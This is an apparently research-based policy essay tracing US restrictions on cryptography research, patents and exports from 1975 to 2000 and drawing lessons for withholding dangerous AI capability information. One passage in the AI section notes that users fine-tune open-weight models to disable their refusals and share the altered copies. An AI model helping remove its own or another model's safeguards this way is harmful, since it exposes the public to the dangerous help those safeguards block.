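# What Restrictions on Cryptography Teach About Restricting Dangerous AI Capability Information

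## What was restricted in cryptography and what is at issue in AI

Cryptography is the study and practice of protecting information with mathematical methods, including encryption and digital signatures. From the 1970s to 2000, the United States and its allies tried to limit who could study it, publish on it, sell it and export it. Governments had little need for such limits before then. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council policy study that Congress requested, describes the field as largely confined to the National Security Agency (NSA) until the 1970s. The NSA intercepts foreign communications for the American government and protects the government's own. Then banks and computer companies began to want ciphers, and university researchers began studying cryptography openly.

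Governments and AI companies now have to decide whether to withhold powerful AI models, the knowledge of how to build them, and some of the models' answers. The cryptography controls were a long and well-documented attempt to restrict mathematics and software, which are a related sort of knowledge.

### Encryption and keys

Encryption turns a readable message into one that an interceptor cannot understand. Following fixed instructions, the sender's computer combines the message with a secret number, called the key, and the receiver's computer uses the key to recover the message. Only the key has to stay secret, so the instructions can be public, as they are for the best-studied ciphers.

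Before the 1970s, sender and receiver used the same key, so one of them had to get it to the other beforehand by a safe route, typically a courier. This works for an army, which knows in advance who will need to talk to whom, but not for the general public. Van Oorschot points out in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* that if every pair among n people needs its own key, the group needs n(n − 1)/2 keys, or about 500 billion for a million people.

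Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, so they don't need a courier to deliver one. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976. Each person has two matching keys, publishes one, and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to that person, but decrypting it takes the private key. Swapping the roles of the keys produces a digital signature. The owner transforms a message with the private key, and anyone can check the result with the public key.

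Public-key cryptography works only if nobody can, in practice, compute the private key from the public one. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the first complete system, RSA, in 1977. Its security relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Public-key methods are slow, so computers mostly use them to agree on a fresh shared key, then encrypt the message itself with that key, as in older systems. Three employees of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had reached most of these ideas, though not signatures, some years earlier, but GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997.

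### Key length

*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a good cipher to a well-made combination lock. A burglar who cannot feel the lock's inner workings has to try combinations one by one. A cipher's key length is the number of bits (zeros and ones) in its key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all, and ten added bits multiply it by 1,024.

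| Key length | Where it comes up | Time to try every key at a billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Limit for quick export approval from 1992 | About 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | The US Data Encryption Standard of 1977 | About 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | Limit for uncontrolled mass-market products that 33 countries agreed on in 1998 | About 585 years |
| 80 bits | The US government's Clipper chip of 1993 | About 38 million years |
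| 128 bits | What customers had come to expect by the late 1990s | About 10²² years |

These times are for the whole search; on average the right key turns up halfway through. A billion guesses a second is a round number, and anyone with more money can go faster by splitting the search among more machines. Blaze and colleagues estimated that in late 1995 a $400 add-on card would find a 40-bit key in about five hours, and $300,000 worth of custom chips would find a 56-bit key in about three hours. Even with a billion times that $300,000 budget, searching for a 128-bit key would still have taken more than a billion years.

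Blaze and colleagues note that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. Export-grade encryption, which manufacturers weakened (usually to 40-bit keys) so that they could sell it abroad, was therefore easier for an eavesdropper to break but saved its users almost no computing. The table assumes a cipher that can't be broken faster than by trying every key. All known public-key systems can be, so they need keys ten or more times as long for the same protection.

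### Why an intelligence agency prefers weak ciphers abroad

Signals intelligence, which means intercepting and reading communications, depends on targets who encrypt badly or not at all. In January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, Bobby Inman said the agency would not stay in the business if it never broke a code. According to an internal NSA history, some staff opposed any public discussion of cryptography because they feared that foreign governments, especially in the Third World, would realize their encryption was weak and buy better machines. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* quotes an agency mathematician, Robert Kibler, who in 1979 thought the "surest hardship" ahead was the growing education of the world at large.

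Even weak encryption makes eavesdropping harder if enough people use it. Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide which messages are worth recording. An encrypted message stands out and gets recorded when few people encrypt, but when many do, the equipment can no longer sort messages this way and its disks fill up. The NSA therefore had reason to care about how common encryption was, as well as how strong.

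The NSA's duty to protect American communications conflicted with its other duty, and both shaped the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and that the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, adopted for unclassified government data. According to the NSA history, NSA staff helped IBM strengthen the design against every attack except trying all the keys. They also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. (The National Research Council puts IBM's original key at 128 bits, which would make the cut much larger.) In 1976, academic critics estimated that breaking the 56-bit cipher would cost about $9 million, while its defenders thought it safe against virtually any attack then feasible.

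### Four targets of control

The controls aimed at research and publication, at software and devices, at technical standards, and at people.

Controls on research and publication reached papers, conference talks, patents and grants. The government could write prepublication review, a government check of a research paper before publication, into research contracts. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it could issue secrecy orders forbidding inventors to disclose their patent applications. The arms-export rules covered technical data as well as machines, which is how a letter from an NSA employee to an engineering society started a public dispute over publication in 1977. The government also hoped for, but did not get, something like its legal power over nuclear weapons information, which is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment anyone thinks of it.

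The US government restricted encryption software and devices through export licences. The rules classed encryption products as munitions, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence from the State Department. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of its policy study, gives two purposes for the system as it stood in the 1990s. Licensing was meant to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world, and to let the government watch and influence what companies built, since exporters had to explain their products to officials first. Americans could legally use any cipher within the United States.

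Technical standards are binding only on federal agencies, but manufacturers then sell the same products to private buyers, so whoever writes a standard influences how strong ordinary encryption is. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES, the federal encryption standard. The government used this influence most openly with the Clipper chip. Its 80-bit cipher was respectable, but federal agencies would hold a spare key, in two parts, for authorised wiretaps. Van Oorschot also traces the 1994 American digital-signature standard to NSA influence. The agency preferred its own algorithm to one based on RSA, which might have spread RSA encryption along with RSA signatures.

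Controls on people limited who could learn about cryptography. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so a talk at an open scientific meeting in the United States could raise a licensing question if foreigners attended. The National Research Council also lists restrictions on contact between cryptographers and foreign visitors among the sources of conflict between universities and the government.

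The controls on cryptography research and on exports had different results. Diffie and Landau call the attempt to control research a dramatic failure and the use of export licences remarkably effective.

The main dates:

- **1975:** The National Bureau of Standards proposes DES.
- **1976:** Diffie and Hellman publish the idea of public-key cryptography.
- **1977:** DES becomes a federal standard, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman invent RSA.
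- **1980:** Researchers begin submitting papers to the NSA for voluntary review.
- **1987:** Congress puts a civilian agency in charge of security standards for unclassified government systems.
- **1992:** The NSA and the software industry agree on quick export approval for 40-bit products.
- **1993:** The White House announces the Clipper chip.
- **1996:** The Commerce Department takes over most encryption exports from the State Department.
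- **1998:** The government relaxes export rules for products with keys of up to 56 bits.
- **2000:** New rules drop key length as the main test and end most of the export controls.

### Dangerous-capability information in AI

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early survey of the problem, observed that AI systems and the knowledge of how to design them can be used for harm as well as good. It proposed that the field explore central licensing of access, and risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern.

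In this report, dangerous-capability information covers two things. The first is information that helps someone build or run a dangerous model, which consists of the methods (the model's design, the training procedure, and the tricks that make training cheaper) and the weights. Methods spread as other scientific results do, through papers and people who change jobs, but a group that learns them still needs data and a great deal of computing power. Weights are a file, so someone who copies them gets the finished model without repeating the work.

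The other is what a model tells its user, where that helps the user cause serious harm. Examples include instructions for making a pathogen more contagious and a working plan for breaking into a hospital's network. The user doesn't need to understand AI. Some of this material is already in libraries, so much depends on how much the model adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a test of this kind for the release of weights, called "marginal risk", which is how far a release raises the danger above what existing models and other technologies already pose. It also warns that small increases can add up.

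A developer's control over a model after release depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, so users send questions and receive answers over the internet without ever holding the weights. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, update its safety filters, cut off access, or shut the system down. The developer can also offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities it withholds from the public.

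A developer loses those powers when it releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Users run copies on their own machines, and the developer cannot see what they do or recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source. Users can also train a copy further ("fine-tuning") until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, then share the altered version, so that one capable person's work serves many others. This is common practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving some users limited access to the weights, so *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects to treating "open" and "closed" as the only choices.

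The two kinds of information are connected through the weights. A person who has them can remove the model's refusals, so releasing the weights also releases any answer the model can give. But keeping a model hosted and making it refuse certain questions does not hide how its developer built it.

### The outcomes to trace

Three effects of restriction are worth following in both cryptography and AI. One is the effect on the supply of experts, meaning how many people can do advanced work in the field and which countries they live in. A restriction might scare students away or push research abroad, but it might also draw attention to the subject.

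Another is the concentration of expertise, meaning how much of it is held by intelligence agencies and a few companies rather than by outsiders who can check their work. This can change independently of the number of experts, because a field may grow quickly while its most advanced results stay with a handful of employers.

The last is security, which a restriction can strengthen for some people and weaken for others. A key short enough for the NSA to read a foreign ministry's cables was also short enough, a few years later, for a thief to read a company's payment records. An AI model that refuses to explain a software flaw delays both the attacker who wants to exploit it and the engineer who has to repair it.

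## Attempts to stop the publication of cryptography research, 1975 to 1990

When university researchers took up cryptography in the 1970s, the NSA had no law that could stop them from publishing. The criminal statute on codes and ciphers covered only classified information, and Diffie and Hellman had invented public-key cryptography without seeing any. Johnson (1998) writes in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the agency's declassified history, that the NSA "hunted diligently" for a way to keep cryptography from going public. Over about five years, people at the agency tried research grants, the arms-export rules, patent secrecy and a new criminal law. In the end they settled for asking researchers to cooperate.

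### Reviewing grant proposals

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that pays for much of American university science, was funding cryptography research, including some of Hellman's. In June 1975 one of its grantees, who also worked with the NSA, told NSF official Fred Weingarten that only the NSA had legal authority to fund such research. Weingarten held up new grants in the field while he checked. Six days later the NSF's lawyers replied that they could find no such law, and that the NSA's lawyers knew of none either. The correspondence appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' investigative report, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

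Two NSA officials visited Weingarten in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave them control over all cryptographic work. He told them that he had already looked into that. As they left, the visitors remarked that they would have to get a law passed. The NSF did agree to send the NSA cryptography proposals for technical comment, as it did with other expert reviewers. But Weingarten refused to accept secret reviews, in which the NSA would advise against funding a project and refuse to say why. When one of the visitors, Cecil Corry, later thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of proposals, Weingarten's superior noted in a memo that he had not agreed to do so.

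Reading proposals was a poor way to catch dangerous results. The NSA had reviewed and approved the proposal that got Ronald Rivest funding for the work on RSA. According to an internal agency history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Rivest's wording was too general for the reviewers to spot the threat. I doubt that sharper reviewers would have helped much. A proposal describes a line of inquiry, and Corry himself had conceded to the NSF that it is hard to predict where basic research in higher mathematics will lead.

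The government later used RSA to exchange keys in the STU-III, its own secure telephone. At the time, though, Inman responded to the RSA work by visiting the director of the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for part of it. According to Johnson, he secured a commitment to coordinate all such grants with the NSA in future.

The sharpest conflict came in the summer of 1980, when Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Leonard Adleman and Rivest. According to Wallerstein (1982), *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to a National Academies report, the NSA judged that publishing the likely results openly would seriously harm national security. Inman proposed that both men talk to the NSA about funding instead. On August 14 an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. When Adleman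 asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter". Inman gave the journal *Science* a milder explanation than the one in his letters, saying that the NSA wanted to start funding research and that these looked like good projects to begin with. Adleman protested, fearing that the NSA would classify whatever it funded.

The NSF eventually funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's award, in December 1980, required him to report any result that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while the government decided. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to that wording and negotiated different terms before he received his grant in September 1981. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the White House settled the wider dispute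 by having both the NSF and the NSA fund cryptography research.

In a 1984 law review note, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce concludes that the NSA had gained control of NSF funding for cryptography. That seems too strong, because the NSF funded the two proposals the NSA most objected to. As a civilian funder that insisted on hearing reasons, the NSF was a real obstacle to the NSA. The NSA may have had more influence over military funders such as the Navy, but its effect there is hard to judge because, as Corrigan-Gibbs points out, they often don't have to explain a refusal.

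### The Meyer letter and the Cornell symposium

Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, had been arguing inside the agency for using the arms-export rules against publication. In July 1977, on Inman's first day as director, Meyer wrote on his own initiative to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper and was planning a symposium at Cornell University. The export rules covered technical data as well as machines. Meyer reasoned that publishing a paper exported its data, so authors needed government approval first and risked prosecution without it. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* soon found out that he worked for the NSA.

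Hellman, who was due to present work at Cornell with his students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. In a memo, Hellman granted that secrecy about cryptography had been enormously useful in the Second World War. He argued that computers had since created a commercial need for cryptography, and that weak commercial cryptography itself threatened national security. He added that he had earlier tried to avoid interfering with the NSA's work, but that its staff would not tell him which subjects to stay away from.

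Schwartz answered three days before the session. He thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution under the arms-export law. Hellman remembers Schwartz telling him that Stanford would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost. Schwartz advised against letting the students, Merkle and Pohlig, speak, because they were not Stanford employees and a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. The students at first wanted to speak, but after talking to their families they agreed to let Hellman present. On October 10 they stood on the stage while he gave their papers, and the government took no action.

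By then there was little left to suppress. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and the inventors had offered their technical report to anyone who sent MIT a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests. Meyer's letter mostly drew attention to the subject. It also brought the agency hostile press coverage and a Senate inquiry, which concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

The letter also exposed how weak the legal theory was. In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get approval before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. It thought a narrower review system, with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards, might be lawful. Researchers did not learn of this opinion until a House subcommittee released it in February 1980. Inman told the subcommittee that he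 disagreed with it, and the rules stayed in place.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

A secrecy order affects only people who apply for a patent. The Patent Office refers sensitive applications to the defence agencies, and if the head of an agency believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the office must issue an order. More than 4,000 orders were in force in the late 1970s. The vast majority covered applications that were already marked as classified because they came from the government or its contractors. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

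George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device, and a university foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, he received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. It allowed him to discuss the device only with federal agents, and the penalty for violating it was two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal.

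Davida could hardly have complied fully with the order. Several students were within earshot when he first heard about it by telephone. The government wanted the names of the people he had sent his technical report to, but his department may already have sent it to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. His chancellor complained to the NSF, newspapers across the country covered the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June.

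Around the time Davida received his order, the NSA obtained another on an inexpensive voice scrambler. Carl Nicolai and two other engineers in Seattle had planned to sell the device to telephone and radio users. Nicolai publicly accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted this order on October 11, 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980.

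Inman later told Congress that a middle-level employee had been able to impose the Davida order, and that it was a well-meaning attempt to enforce a limit others had already passed. His staff had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat. He also said the NSA had given the inventors free advertising, because customers would assume that a device the agency wanted to restrict must be good.

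The law restricted inventors who sought patents but not those who published the same methods, and better procedures could not fix this. Inman said there would have been no question of a secrecy order if Davida had published in academic journals. The NSA began requiring a board of senior employees to agree to each order, and it rescinded 62 old orders in a single year. By 1980 it had seven left. Six covered inventions from the 1930s and the other dated from 1967, so none of them restricted the new academic work.

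### The draft Cryptologic Information Protection Act

After the Meyer affair, Inman asked two groups to study what the agency should do. A board of senior staff gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade companies and academics to comply voluntarily. He first sought a new law.

Daniel Silver, the NSA's chief lawyer, circulated a draft Cryptologic Information Protection Act. It would have created a US Cryptologic Board that could restrict the dissemination of sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years. Violators would have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Unlike a secrecy order, the restriction could have applied to material that nobody had tried to patent. The time limit suggests that the drafters hoped to delay dissemination rather than prevent it permanently.

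Johnson calls the draft "basically dead on arrival" and finds no evidence that anyone seriously considered it. Congress and the Carter administration both wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade and technology. While the NSA's senior staff recommended more control, Carter signed a directive that gave the Commerce Department responsibility for cryptography outside national security, including dealings with the private sector. Hellman also saw a practical problem with reviewing papers, since researchers would give a hundred talks before submitting anything.

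The agency returned to the idea in 1980, when it suggested legislation to a committee of academics, who rejected it. According to Pierce, the proposal would have made it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without a licence if publication was likely to have a "discernible adverse impact" on national security.

### Voluntary review before publication

That committee grew out of a visit Inman had made to Berkeley, where he faced hostile faculty members. For an hour, he recalled, the discussion was "a dialogue of the deaf". Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the danger if the admiral was telling the truth about it. The two sides began to discuss compromises, and the faculty asked for an honest broker. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, took the role and set up the Public Cryptography Study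 Group in 1980.

The group had nine members, among them mathematicians and computer scientists whom professional societies had nominated, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. The members neither sought nor received security clearances, so they could not examine the evidence of harm. They accepted the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis, which worried the House Committee on Government Operations. Partly because they could not assess the need for secrecy, they rejected compulsory review. They recommended a trial of a voluntary system, which Wallerstein describes:

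1. The NSA consulted the technical societies, decided which research areas to cover, and invited authors to send in their manuscripts.
2. An author sent the manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returned it promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explained them "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five. The NSA's director appointed two members and the president's science adviser appointed three.
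5. The author and the journal then decided what to do. Neither had to take part in the first place, or to follow the advice.

Hellman voted for the plan. Inman had talked to him privately, and he had come to accept that the government had a legitimate interest in his work. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued against any restraints. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also thought a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as support for government controls.

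By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It judged that two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to the satisfaction of everyone involved.

The agency was still uneasy because it disliked the precedent and saw a danger in reviewing a paper for security while a journal was reviewing it for publication. It most feared a "blockbuster", a paper reporting an advance so radical that publishing it would do serious damage. One paper could shorten the life of many machines, because codes stay in service for a long time. In 1982 the government was still using some equipment from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030. The paper's author might never have agreed to submit anything, and the agency expected this risk to grow as more people entered the field.

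Wallerstein also doubted that the system would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency understood the subject and used it daily, and problem papers were rare.

### How well the review system worked

Pierce declared in 1984 that voluntary review "has failed". He cited a journalist's judgment that researchers had all but ignored it, and the case of a scientist who turned down an NSF grant for fear of NSA control. But Pierce was arguing for a statute to replace the system, and the journalist's judgment is hard to reconcile with Wallerstein's figures. If cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, the 46 papers sent for review in about two years were more than a fifth of their output, though some may have come from places like MIT that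 would have sent them anyway. Pierce's claim that the NSA did not get the review of every relevant paper that it wanted is better supported.

Johnson is much milder, writing that review was "less of a real than an imagined threat" to free speech because the NSA asked for few changes and authors could easily make most of them. The agency once helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, who thanked it. ACM (1994), a report by a panel of the main American computing society, likewise found no long-term chilling effects, though it mentions that some authors did not publish after the NSA asked them not to. The National Research Council reached the same conclusion two years later.

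These favourable verdicts are less independent than they look, because the National Research Council cites the ACM panel, and Johnson relies on the panel and an interview with a former NSA policy official. They also concern a different question from Pierce's. A system can leave researchers almost undisturbed and still fail to stop the publication of a blockbuster, and a voluntary system with few requests for changes is likely to do both.

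The sources disagree about when review ended. ACM and the National Research Council describe it as still running in the mid-1990s. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had grown so rapidly. Perhaps nobody formally abolished it, and it stopped mattering as the field grew beyond the small group who had agreed to it.

The damage the NSA had feared from publication came more slowly than it expected. Inman recalled that foreign governments and others encrypted less of their traffic than the agency had projected. Good systems eventually became available, but few people outside governments wanted them: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Hellman added that even people who use strong cryptography often make mistakes, such as choosing bad keys, that let an intelligence agency read their messages.

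Outsiders cannot check Inman's account against the NSA's interception records, but one piece of evidence from the time supports it. In 1979, two years after the invention of RSA, a panel appointed by Inman examined codebreaking by G Group, the NSA division that had warned most strongly about Third World countries buying better ciphers. Johnson reports that the panel found the group's codebreaking at an all-time peak. The panel also saw troubling trends, including the spread of techniques once known only to specialists. Publication had made strong cryptography possible for anyone, but a foreign ministry still had to learn about it, buy equipment and use it properly.

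Both men later had second thoughts. Inman said that if he faced the decision again, he would worry less about preserving the NSA's ability to eavesdrop and more about how quickly researchers could supply cryptography to protect companies and the government. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm that weak security outside government can cause.

Hellman regretted how he had made up his mind. During the dispute he had caught himself thinking that he should forget what was right, because he would never have more influence on society. Years later he watched a documentary in which scientists explained why they had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat, and he recognised the same habit of deciding first and finding reasons afterwards. He still thinks he would have done most of what he did, but he had not known that when he decided. He told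 Corrigan-Gibbs that the work could have been "something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

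## Export licences for encryption software

The NSA could only ask researchers to cooperate, but companies needed the government's permission to sell encryption abroad. For most of the Cold War, few companies minded because they had few foreign customers for encryption. By the 1990s, American software makers were selling worldwide and their customers were asking for security, so export licensing became the main fight over cryptography.

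### How licensing worked

The United States had two systems of export control. The State Department ran the stricter one, for goods on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department ran the other, for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. After the Second World War nearly all the buyers of cryptography were governments, so officials treated every cipher product as a munition. According to Diffie and Landau, officials kept doing so long after most observers had stopped thinking it reasonable.

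A munitions licence had to name the product and the actual customer. The National Research Council reports that the State Department could take as long as it needed, could refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest, and did not have to defend its decision in court. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and could refuse only on specific grounds. It also had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether suppliers outside the control's reach could provide the same thing. The State Department could ignore foreign suppliers and block a sale even when the customer could easily buy elsewhere.

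These rules suited arms dealers better than software companies. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would take to buy even a major computer system. Software makers also sold through resellers, who might not know the final buyer or might not want to tell the manufacturer who it was.

Officials and companies gave the National Research Council different accounts of how long licensing took. The NSA counted from the day it received a formal application, and by that measure it usually answered within a few weeks. Companies also counted the earlier negotiations, in which they learned what they would have to change. Officials pointed out that they approved nearly every application, but companies that expected a refusal after informal talks never applied. One company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices,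 after government contacts had told it that approval would be a formality. Some companies would criticise the system only in confidence because they feared hurting their next application.

The government made exceptions. Banks could get strong encryption for money transactions, and foreign offices of American companies could usually get it for internal use. By 1990 the Commerce Department had also taken over export control of products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering. The controls were therefore strictest on general-purpose software for ordinary foreign customers.

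Officials tried to separate military from civilian ciphers by strength. Diffie and Landau explain that this failed because a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

### How export rules weakened products at home

The export rules also affected what Americans could conveniently buy at home. Diffie and Landau trace this effect to the economics of the computer industry. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Its engineers had to design security into a product because encryption added to a finished system works poorly. The company could have built a stronger version for Americans, but it would have had to pay for two products and make them work together, and foreign customers would have known they were getting the weaker one. So most companies built a single version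 that was weak enough to export.

Foreign sales were probably a smaller share for software alone. Walker (1993), the president of a computer-security company, told a House subcommittee that most software companies earned 35 to 40 per cent of their revenue from exports. That is still too much to give up for a feature few customers had asked for.

The National Research Council found that export controls were weakening the encryption Americans used in well-known products. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption only in the United States and Canada. Anyone in the world could download the other version, so Netscape limited its encryption to export strength. Downloading was easier than going to a shop, and far more Americans ended up with the weaker browser. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system everywhere with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans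 could replace the module with a stronger one, but the council expected that many never would.

Writing a second version of the code was fairly cheap. Most of the extra cost came from marketing, manufacturing and supporting two products for years. Uncertainty also did damage. One company expected trouble with the licence, so it removed all the cryptography from a product, including identity checks that it could have exported freely.

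Diffie and Landau believe the government came to use export controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad. The FBI knew about the domestic effect, and told the National Research Council that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products within the United States. This does not prove that officials kept the rules for that reason, though the council does list influence over commercial development among the purposes of licensing.

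This influence depended on weak American demand for strong encryption. If enough customers had insisted on it, companies would have found it worthwhile to make a domestic version.

### The 40-bit deal

In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed that mass-market software could qualify for the Commerce Department's easier rules if it used one of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key. Both ciphers were trade secrets of RSA Data Security, which sold the RSA system. The product also had to prevent users from altering the encryption, and any public key used to exchange secret keys could be no longer than 512 bits. To prove compliance, the manufacturer encrypted test data with a key supplied by the State Department, which checked the result.

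The National Research Council looked for a technical analysis behind the figure of 40 bits, found none, and concluded that the number was probably a political compromise. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month by the crudest methods. The deal can't have entirely pleased the NSA either, since even weak encryption makes intercepted messages harder to sort once enough people use it.

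The weakness soon became public. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, decrypted a test order to Netscape's online shop after eight days of searching on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A few months later an MIT undergraduate did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer, also in eight days.

### The Clipper chip and key escrow

The government then tried to give people strong encryption while keeping a way to read their messages. In 1992 AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device that used the 56-bit DES cipher. According to the National Research Council, officials feared that a mass market for such devices would obstruct court-approved wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House announced an alternative, the Clipper chip. Federal agencies would hold spare keys to each chip for the authorities to use, an arrangement called key escrow. The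 chip's cipher was classified, so outsiders could not examine it.

Almost everyone who submitted written comments opposed the plan. The government still adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994, and AT&T put the Clipper chip in its telephone device. That May, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, call his discovery the final blow, but Clipper already faced opposition from technical experts, civil-liberties groups and companies. It attracted few private buyers. The same cipher was more successful within the government, which specified it in a 1995 order for 750,000 devices to encrypt military messages.

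After Clipper failed, the administration tried to get companies to build in government access by offering export permission in return. In 1995 it proposed to let them export software with 64-bit keys if an approved third party held copies of the keys.

### The retreat from 1996 to 2000

Thirteen of the sixteen members of the panel that wrote the National Research Council's study received security clearances, so they could examine secret evidence that the academic study group of 1980 had never seen. Many members were former officials, and opponents of the government's policy expected the panel to endorse it. But in 1996 the panel concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended making DES products easy to export and gradually loosening the other controls without abolishing them.

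The administration did not follow this advice at first. Later that year it offered to let companies export 56-bit DES products during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop "key recovery", in which an outside agent would hold a spare key and give it to the authorities on a lawful request. This was key escrow, renamed because the old name had become unpopular. According to a trade-magazine article, *Past, Present, and Future*, companies also had to submit their business and marketing plans for approval and report their progress every six months. At the end of 1996 the Commerce Department took over licensing for most encryption exports, but the licensing staff moved over from the State Department, and companies doubted that much would change.

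In September 1998, before the window closed, the government abandoned the plan and allowed most 56-bit exports without requiring key recovery. By then customers expected 128-bit keys, so the concession was worth much less than it would have been in 1992.

The administration still hoped to persuade its allies to restrict exports of strong encryption too. During the Cold War the United States and its allies had coordinated export controls through a committee called COCOM. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was a looser group of 33 countries that included former members of the Soviet bloc. In 1998 American negotiators persuaded the group to lift controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that members would control anything stronger. But each country applied the group's control list at its own discretion, and some had never restricted encryption before.

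On September 16, 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would relax its controls. The rules of January 14, 2000, lifted most restrictions on "retail" products of any key length, meaning those that companies sold widely and did not customise for each buyer. A company submitted a product for one technical review and could ship it after 30 days if the government had not responded. People who published free source code only had to notify the government. In June the European Union ended controls on exports among its members and to close partners, including the United States, and in July the American government announced similar treatment for exports to Europe and several other allies. The regulations that followed in October covered 23 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

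The government kept the powers that mattered most for intelligence. Companies still had to submit products for review and report many exports. The Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that licensing still let officials examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The retail category also excluded products that protect large communications networks, which Diffie and Landau describe as the main targets of American interception. They call the new rules a clever compromise between business and the intelligence agencies.

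### Why the controls ended

The internet did the most to change the politics of export licences. Companies that wanted to sell and bank online needed encryption for customers they had never met, so rules that had once concerned a few equipment makers now mattered to many more industries. The internet also made it easy to send software across borders.

Open-source software, whose source code is published for anyone to use and change, made licensing harder still. The rules were designed for identifiable manufacturers selling finished products, so they worked badly against loose groups of programmers in many countries. If an American company left encryption out of an open-source operating system, foreign programmers could add it far more easily than they could to a product whose code was secret. Court challenges on free-speech grounds also threatened the government's power over published code.

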